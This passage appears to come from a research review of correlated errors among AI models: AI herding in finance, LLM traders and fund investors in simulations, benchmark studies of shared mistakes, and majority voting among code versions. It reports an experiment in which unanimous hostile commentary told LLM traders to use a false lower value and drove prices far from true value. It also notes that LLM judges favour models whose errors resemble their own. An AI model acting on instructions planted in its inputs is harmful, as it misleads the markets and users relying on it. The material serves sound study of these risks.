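where φ is the share of traders who use AI, ρ measures how much of their error is common, β is the fraction of a pricing error that passes into the real value, and λ′ is the effect of trades on the price. Each round of the loop adds *r* times the previous round, so the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, which is the source of their claim that AI makes losses in extreme events 18–54% larger.

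These percentages come from a formula with estimated inputs. Nobody has observed extreme losses of that size and traced them to AI. The inputs are also shaky:

- **Common error (ρ = 0.60).** Returns differ 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. In the model, this means that 1 − ρ² = 0.64, so ρ = 0.6, provided that AI and human traders' individual errors are equally large.
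- **Feedback (β = 0.28).** Meng and Chen take this from how long gaps last between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts. They admit that such gaps would also last if investors were simply learning slowly.
- **Use of AI (φ = 0.70).** They infer this from the growing similarity of portfolios, which is the very thing that the model says AI causes.

Meng and Chen's theory also misinterprets market depth. Following the standard model of trading, they define λ as how far an order of a given size moves the price, so a low λ means a deep market that absorbs trades easily. They find that λ falls as more traders use AI, because market makers can partly predict their similar orders. By their own definition, this makes the market deeper, yet they describe it as a loss of depth. The error matters because λ′ is in the denominator of *r*, and its fall makes the risk accelerate as AI spreads.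 Read literally, the formula implies that losses grow faster because trades move prices less. Their simpler result, that a common error does not average out, does not depend on this.

Their evidence comes from the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their shareholdings. The full dataset has 99.5 million holdings from 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024. They compared portfolios using cosine similarity, which is 0 for portfolios with nothing in common and 1 for portfolios with identical proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, and it reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

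Portfolios did become more alike, though only slightly on average, and it is much less clear that AI was responsible. The comparisons stop at the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so they don't cover traders' use of today's language models. Index funds also grew over these years, and a few very large technology companies came to make up more of the market. Both changes would make portfolios more alike even without AI.

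Meng and Chen address this with an *instrumental variable*, which should affect how similar a manager's portfolio is to others only through the manager's use of AI. Theirs multiplies the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio held in the 50 most widely held securities by the average similarity of all other managers' portfolios. They call the first part "technology receptivity". But a manager who already owned the most popular shares will look more like its peers as the peers buy more of those shares, whether or not anyone uses AI. Both parts of the instrument describe holdings, not technology. Meng and Chen themselves say that, in the first stage of the analysis, the instrument predicts how much a manager's portfolio converges with others.

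Meng and Chen ran several checks. The instrument still worked among managers with no index investments, and a version based on the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue gave similar results. However, the Nvidia version uses the same measure of popular holdings, so it shares the main weakness. Meng and Chen call their evidence "suggestive", which is fair for the rise in similarity, but the 18–54% figure deserves less confidence.

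### Language models as traders

Unlike studies of holdings data, experiments can control what AI traders know. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios each, varying recent price movements, analysts' views, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what remained between models.

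If the remaining parts have an average correlation of ρ and a variance of σ², the average over *N* traders has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². The first term shrinks to zero as *N* grows, leaving ρσ². In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging could not remove 0.010 of it, so pooling many models would remove only about half the variance. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation, where errors were independent, averaging 25 estimates removed 96% of it.

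The parts left after subtracting the response to the price gap were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is too weak to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. The eight models they list come from four companies, two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs in a panel of seven come from the same company. The pairs are also not independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. The remaining parts include good judgement as well as error, and a shared reaction to analysts' views may be perfectly sensible.

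Ross and colleagues then had the models trade in simulated markets. Each market had one asset, a market maker who adjusted the price after each round, and a mixture of language-model traders and *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. All the language-model traders in a market used the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash). The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. The researchers measured the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value.

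The tracking error was smaller when there were more language-model traders. With no noise traders left, the price was on average 1.3 to 2.1 away from the true value, depending on the model. The traders acted alike, but on accurate information, so they brought the price back to its true value faster.

In another experiment, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. This reversed the result. The price drifted further as the number of language-model traders rose, until the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. With neutral commentary, all of the models' orders moved the price in the right direction. With the hostile commentary, only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did.

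The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous, never stopped, reached every trader, and contained instructions as well as claims. The market also had no noise traders, so it had nobody who had missed the commentary and could profit by buying the underpriced asset. The experiment shows how much damage an attacker could do by controlling what all the traders read, but not how likely that is in a real market. Ross and colleagues tested only markets with one model each, so they did not check whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. Their equations suggest that it would not help much, because a false story that every trader reads affects models from every company. A deployer would therefore get little protection from adding a second model that reads the same poisoned news feed.

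### Investors deciding whether to run

The economists Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues got less uniform results from a different game. *Ex Machina*, their working paper, which the European Central Bank published but which does not represent its views, replaced the investors in a mutual fund with AI agents. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose to withdraw their money now or wait. Withdrawing pays 1 for certain. The strength of the fund's investments is a number between 0 and 1. Waiting pays up to twice that number, but it pays less for every investor who withdraws, because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them.

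If the strength is 0.6, waiting pays 1.2 when nobody else withdraws, but only about 0.79 when the other 29 do. As in a bank run, each investor should therefore wait if the others wait and withdraw if the others withdraw. Either outcome can sustain itself when the strength is between 0.5 and roughly 0.77. Below that range withdrawing always pays more, and above it waiting does.

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with language-model agents. *Q-learning* is a simple trial-and-error method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Each Q-learning agent played 500,000 rounds of the game, while the language-model agents played once, with no practice. All the language-model agents were DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, but each investor's decision came from a separate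 request with the same instructions.

In the uncertain range, the Q-learning agents all withdrew below a strength of about 0.56 and all waited above it. The language-model agents split, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the lowest randomness setting. According to their written reasoning, they split because some expected the other investors to settle on the outcome best for everyone, some expected them to play safe, and some treated their choices as a coin toss. The game gives no reason to prefer any of these assumptions, and tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to change the answer.

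In the next experiment, the fund paid agents who waited either in full or nothing, with the same average payment as before. The language-model agents hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning agents withdrew far too often, even when the fund was strong enough that waiting was always the better choice. Every time the fund paid nothing, they lowered their estimate of what waiting was worth. They then waited less often and had fewer chances to learn that it usually paid well. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. These agents learned separately and had no common vendor, but they had suffered the same losses and learned the same lesson from them, much as the funds of 2007 had.

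The language-model agents behaved less alike only when more than one outcome was reasonable. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate measurement of the fund's strength, they all reasoned the same way, working out a cutoff and withdrawing if their measurement was below it. At a strength of 0.55, 14 waited and 16 withdrew, only because their measurements differed.

Using one model everywhere makes identical decisions likely when the problem has a single well-known solution, but does not guarantee them. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which partly hides the variation that Anand and colleagues found. Averaging suits a question about the models' general tendencies, but it makes the models look more consistent than they are in individual decisions.

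Variation between copies of one model is still a weak safeguard. Anand and colleagues found that fewer agents withdrew when the instructions described the game without mentioning funds or money. A change in the wording of the instructions in widely used investment software could move all its customers' decisions in the same direction. The study used only one language model, so it cannot show whether a mixture of models would have varied more.

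### Deployers outside finance

The finance models apply to other deployers in one important respect, because a hospital, like the funds of 2007, cannot tell from testing its own software how many others would fail at the same time.

The spiral is harder to apply outside finance. A fund in a crisis sells because it has borrowed, and its sales cause losses for others. Most hospitals, power companies and shops do not hold assets they must sell within the day when a model fails, and one hospital's outage does not make another's software worse. If a model they share stops working, the initial harm may be as widespread as in finance, but it need not grow with each round. Prices in 2007 could recover because the underlying companies were unharmed. Recovery after an outage depends on the service. A bank can send a delayed payment the next morning, but a hospital can't always give a treatment late.

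Besides overloading a shared backup provider, some deployers outside finance could still make things worse for each other by reacting at the same time. If millions of home batteries and heating systems follow advice from similar models, they could all delay drawing power until the same cheap hour and cause a surge in demand. None of the three studies models such reactions, so we can't use their effect sizes to estimate the harm.

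Finance also has protections that most other deployers lack. Banks must hold capital, their owners' money, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, including losses from a faulty credit model. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is staff who can do the work without the software. Keeping them costs money every year, and their skills fade without practice. In Meng and Chen's model, human judgement gets worse the longer a firm relies on AI. In their simulation, the shift to heavy reliance on AI took about eight years, and the shift back took more than fifteen after the pressure to use AI had gone. These speeds depend on assumptions about how fast skills decay, but the shift back seems likely to be slower for any skill that takes years to learn.

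Financial authorities also collect information about exposures. Meng and Chen could measure how alike portfolios were only because large US managers must report their holdings every quarter. Supervisors have begun to survey banks' use of AI, but there is no comparable public record of which models hospitals or electricity companies depend on.

Finally, a central bank can act as *lender of last resort*. Because it can create money, it can lend within hours to a sound bank that has run out of cash. Nobody can create a replacement for a proprietary model after its provider has withdrawn it, and a government that kept an open-weight model in reserve would still need deployers to have installed and tested it beforehand. However, firms that expect no rescue have more reason to prepare for a failure, at least for the damage they would bear themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues blame deposit insurance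 and emergency lending, together with owners' limited liability, for encouraging banks to take too many risks.

Banks' protections would also do little against a failure that starts outside finance. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a fault in an AI system running an electricity grid or a telephone network could stop digital payments and trading, and quickly become a financial crisis. Capital can cover a bank's losses in such a case, but it cannot restore the power or the network that the bank needs to make payments.

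## Experiments: do different language models make the same mistakes?

The models of hiring assumed that separate evaluators make independent mistakes. Researchers can check this assumption for language models because public leaderboards have tested hundreds of them on the same thousands of questions and published every answer.

### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers compare how often two models agree with how often they would expect them to agree by chance, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

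Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with four options each. A gets 700 right and B gets 800. If their errors are independent, B also gets a fifth of A's 300 wrong answers wrong, or 60. With three wrong options to choose from, they pick the same one on a third of those 60. The right-hand column gives invented results for a pair whose errors are more alike.

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
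|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 620 |
| Only one right | 380 | 260 |
| Both wrong, same wrong option | 20 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different wrong options | 40 | 48 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Here the wrong answers matched on 72 of 120 questions, or 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

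Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also counted agreement on right answers. In the table, the models give the same answer to 692 questions, while 580 would be expected by chance. Their measure, CAPA, divides the excess agreement by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.692 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.27. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of its final answer.

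Other studies use the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists of right and wrong answers, which is 0.33 here. This measure ignores which wrong option each model chose, but it reflects the fact that they fail together on 120 questions instead of 60. Joint failures matter to deployers because a customer rejected by two banks is no better off if the banks' filters made different mistakes.

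### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

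Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various features of the models affected agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Predicted agreement there was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points.

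A provider's name can therefore be a poor guide to whether a second model is different. The most extreme example on HELM was a pair of models, one from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other would have gotten practically the same errors from both.

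Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The trend appeared on both benchmarks they used and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A few models with a different basic design from the transformer did not seem to break it.

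Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model as a judge to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

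Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-text answers without an answer key. One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a much smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small model scored 41% and Llama 51%. The bias extended beyond model families, and all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A firm that uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors they share.

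The hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues tested earlier theories on real résumés. Twenty models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top-scoring quarter of applicants. If twenty firms all use one model for the same job, 75% of applicants get no interview from any of them. If each firm picks applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% is not a count of errors.

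They also simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill. As the theory predicts, firms hired worst when they all used the same model. They hired best when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did. In this case, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

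The chance baselines behind these results treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the table consist of 500 easy ones, which A and B always get right, and 500 hard ones, on which A is wrong 60% of the time and B 40%. A still makes 300 errors and B 200. If their errors on the hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 0.6 × 0.4 × 500 = 120 questions, which is the observed number.

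The conclusion therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with a baseline that accounts only for accuracy, the models fail together twice as often as independent models would, but the excess disappears when the baseline also accounts for question difficulty. Had they failed together on 100 questions, that would still have been more than the 60 expected from accuracy alone, but fewer than the 120 expected when difficulty is included.

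Models can choose the same wrong answer simply because it is the most tempting one. If one wrong option attracts three-quarters of all mistaken answers and the other two share the rest equally, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They acknowledged that their measure ignores such differences between questions and between options.

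Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this objection in full in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) They argue that nobody can say models agree "too much" without choosing a baseline for independence and a set of models and questions to study.

To account for question difficulty, they used item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has an easiness *d* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(*a*θ + *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. After fitting these values, they subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and measured how the differences correlated between models. On the HELM data, most of the apparent similarity disappeared,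 and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, the correlations also shrank, but some structure remained.

This method's weakness is that it estimates difficulty from the same models it compares. A question looks hard if most models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the method counts it as difficulty and misses the correlation. Jo and colleagues showed this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. These models probably share much of their design and training data, yet they appeared to be nearly independent of each other. Their similarity emerged as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. The same happened with 57 simpler models that they had trained to predict people's incomes.

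The choice of models can also make errors look more widely shared than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might indicate shared gaps in knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the answer's content, and it depended on a single small model.

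A baseline can also be too flexible. If it allows each model its own probability of success on each question, an analyst can set that probability to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong. The baseline then accounts for all the agreement between models, so even identical models look independent. Jo and colleagues conclude that analysts should decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, repeat the analysis with several defensible baselines, and investigate any differences in the results.

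For their own two datasets, Jo and colleagues let each model have two kinds of ability instead of one. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to which subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, a single ability described the models well, which could mean either that they err independently or that they are too alike for the method to tell the difference.

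The dispute is more about causes than about harm. A and B fail together on 120 questions whichever baseline an analyst prefers, and if they were payment filters at two banks, 120 customers would be unable to pay from either. But the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If the questions are hard for any system, using a variety of models will not help. If the models share a gap in their training, a differently built model or a trained person might succeed. Comparing models with people could help separate these two explanations, though Jo and colleagues point out that the analyst must then choose which people to use.

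### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in the two 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so for each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. Models still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. However, the study estimated how often both models would be wrong from each model's overall error rate, without adjusting for the difficulty of each question, so hard questions may account for part of the excess.

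Tieman and Markou also used models' free-text answers to unrelated prompts to try to predict which pairs would make the same mistakes. They measured how different two models' writing was by compressing their texts together, since texts with similar patterns then take up less space. The excess of shared wrong answers was 17% of the largest possible excess in the most similar fifth of pairs and 9% in the most different fifth. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors in this way. They have not yet tested whether a deployer could use their measure to choose a better pair of models.

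*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, as judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, they were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. Among the six most capable models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

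When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average for the six barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured difficulty by the errors of the open-weight models. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the errors of the capable models, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

Models with more correlated errors can still fail together less often if each makes fewer errors. If two models each have an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong on a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) of questions. This share is 0.34² + 0.20 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 16%, for the open-weight models and 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 5%, for the three models from different companies. Joint failures are less than a third as common among the three models, although their correlation is almost three times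 as high. But when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open-weight models.

The rise in correlation may also partly reflect faulty questions. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 20 wrong answers in its key. This hardly affects a model that makes 300 real errors, but a model that makes only 20 appears to make about 40. About half of those apparent errors come from the key, and every other good model shares them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. On one question, the listed answer was B and all four models chose D, which could reflect a common misconception or a mistake in the key. Only 12 questions had shared wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result.

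More specialised tests can show even higher agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This was often because one wrong option was attractive, so this figure should also be compared with a better baseline than random guessing. But if someone asks two chatbots about a contract and both have the same misconception, the harm is the same whatever caused it.

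### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of faulty answer keys, because events determine the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every event. The error was the probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

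The correlation of 0.77 does not by itself show that the models forecast in similar ways, because errors on the same questions can be correlated even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose half of all questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters who know nothing make independent guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, because the same outcome makes both of them too high or too low. The human range comes from a 2014 paper, so it cannot refer to the same questions. The résumé ratings in the hiring experiment have a similar problem, since an unusual human rating pushes every model's error in the same direction.

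Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A well-calibrated forecaster's errors would average about zero over so many questions. On 27% of the questions, all three models were confidently right, perhaps because the outcomes were in their training data. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

Shared errors are more dangerous if people adopt them, because human judgement then stops being an independent check. To look for this, the paper compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions just before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with its first forecasts on them from February 2023 onwards. The community had moved towards the models' answers, but those answers also tended to be closer to the truth, which forecasters were learning anyway. After adjusting for this, the community moved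 about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.7.

The paper reports no detectable influence, but it estimates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The test also measured whether forecasters in early 2023 moved towards the answers of three models that did not yet exist. At the time, they could consult only much earlier versions of ChatGPT. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. A loan officer who sees one model's recommendation on every application may be more likely to defer to it.

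The paper also compared which topics people and models were most biased on. Across five topics, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. The paper suggests that the models had inherited human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but the later figure is based on as few as six questions per topic, and the change was not statistically significant.

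### From test questions to deployed systems

Deployers rarely use a model on its own. They add instructions, company documents, filters and sometimes a human check, and each of these affects which inputs cause errors. Hospitals that use the same model may make different mistakes because their instructions differ, and hospitals that use different models may make the same mistakes because they consult the same drug database. Tieman and Markou tested models without these additions, which they note could increase or reduce the differences between models.

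Multiple-choice questions also limit the ways a model can be wrong. Two models that each write a mistaken paragraph about a contract will seldom write the same one, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues measured shared errors in free text. But many automated decisions have even fewer options than an exam question. A payment filter can only allow or block a payment, so two filters that are both wrong about it have made the same mistake.

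For the models of 2026, the finding that seems most likely to hold is that the most accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies, because it appears in both older and newer data. How similar those mistakes are is much less certain. Many current products also search the web before answering, which could replace errors from memory with errors from whatever page the models read.

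Even an exact measure of shared errors would not be enough to work out how often firms fail at the same time. Benchmarks measure whether two models fail on the same question, but two banks with identical models hardly ever screen the same payment. If the model wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand, each bank will have scattered errors on different days. Firms fail together when the same input, or the same kind of input, reaches many of them at once, such as when one person applies to every lender in a city or a new type of fraud spreads through a sector within days. An attacker can cause this deliberately by sending the same text to every firm. Estimating how often firms fail together would require dated error records from the firms themselves.

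## Experiments: how much safety a second model adds

Benchmarks measure how often two models err on the same question, but not what a deployer gains by running both. Software engineers studied the gain from running redundant programs long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

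### What a vote is worth

Suppose each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent. Exactly two versions then fail on a share 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three on *p*³, so a majority vote fails on 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each version fails on 5% of inputs, the majority fails on 3 × 0.0025 − 2 × 0.000125 = 0.00725 of them, or about 0.7%. The vote removes about six failures out of seven, and a vote of five versions would cut the rate to about 0.12%.

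The gain shrinks quickly if some inputs make every version fail. In this table, each version still fails 5% of the time, but part of that 5% comes from inputs on which all versions fail.

| Part of each version's 5% that all share | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All 5 percentage points | 5% | 5% |

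Voting can't lower the failure rate below the rate of failures the versions share. When half of each version's failures are shared, going from three versions to five lowers the failure rate by only about 0.2 points.

Inputs that are hard for every version also reduce the gain from voting, just as hard questions raised the overlap between models on benchmarks. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out for software in 1985. Suppose each version fails on 1% of easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, and on 41% of hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 5%. Even if the versions fail independently on any given input, a majority of three fails 3.7% of the time, because at least two of them are often wrong on a hard input. Voting makes things worse on inputs where each version is wrong more than half the time. If three versions each fail on 60% of some type of input, the majority fails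 on about 65% of it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model that writes software and another that checks it. With the failure rates above, both would fail on about 1.7% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²), compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent.

### Twenty-seven student programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

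Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities.

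Avizienis and his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using a method close to the one their critics favoured. They added that two programs can fail on the same input because of entirely different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Comparing the programs' faults would miss this kind of correlation.

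The reply also shows that voting helped a great deal. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. That is about 94% fewer failures, but still more than 30 times the roughly one in a million expected if the programs failed independently. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. American aviation rules, as Knight and Leveson describe them, allow no more than about one failure of a critical system per billion hours of operation. Testing a single system for that long would take 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

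### Programs written by AI

Hiring several teams to write the same program is expensive, so the method was rarely used. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are again studying whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code by itself. The agents used 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

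In the million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. In 429 tests, more than one program failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these shared failures came from one geometric error. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from different agents.

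Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting, though, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the collection. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, and a group's average of 131 would be a much smaller improvement. The published counts are also consistent with about 18 programs failing on practically the same 419 inputs. In that case, any group with two or more of those programs would fail on all 419, while almost every other group would never fail. Voting protected against one bad program,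 which had passed the same entry tests as the good ones, but not when two of the three had made the same mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems instead of one. They had twelve models solve the problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests, combined them in groups of three and five, and counted a problem as solved only if the majority passed every remaining test.

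The study's main measure is the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, and voting would solve 95% with independent failures but actually solves 91%, voting has gained 3 of a possible 7 points, or 43%. The study found 43% for groups of three and 44% for groups of five. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. A firm that asks one model the same question in three different ways therefore gets little of the benefit of using three models.

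The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the overall success rates. The study reports that single programs solved 88% of problems on average, but its counts imply that only about 68% of the programs it kept passed every test. Its baseline also treats all the tests in a problem as equally hard, as in some of the benchmark studies, so part of the shortfall from independence probably comes from some tests being harder than others.

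No combination in the study beat the strongest single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 98% of problems alone and 97% when combined with GPT-4.1-mini. In the two launch-interceptor experiments, no vote could have beaten the best program either, because several programs never failed. Voting improves on a typical version, which helps when nobody knows in advance which version is best. A firm that can find out by testing may do better using the best model alone.

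In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models had in common. This conflicts with the benchmark studies, in which more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Nogueira's tests left out the largest models available, so they don't show whether the best models of 2026 are still this different when they write code.

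### When there are only two models

When two models disagree, there is no majority to settle the matter, so the firm must decide what to do. Engineers have long built systems that compare two programs. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The crew can then land the aircraft using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree.

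Suppose a bank uses two models to check whether to allow each payment, each model is wrong 5% of the time, and a person reviews every disagreement. If the errors are independent, the models disagree on 9.5% of payments and are both wrong on 0.25%, which nobody reviews because the models agree. If half of each model's errors are shared, they disagree on only 4.9% of payments and are both wrong on 2.6%. The second pair looks better to the bank because it creates about half as much review work, but it lets through about ten times as many errors.

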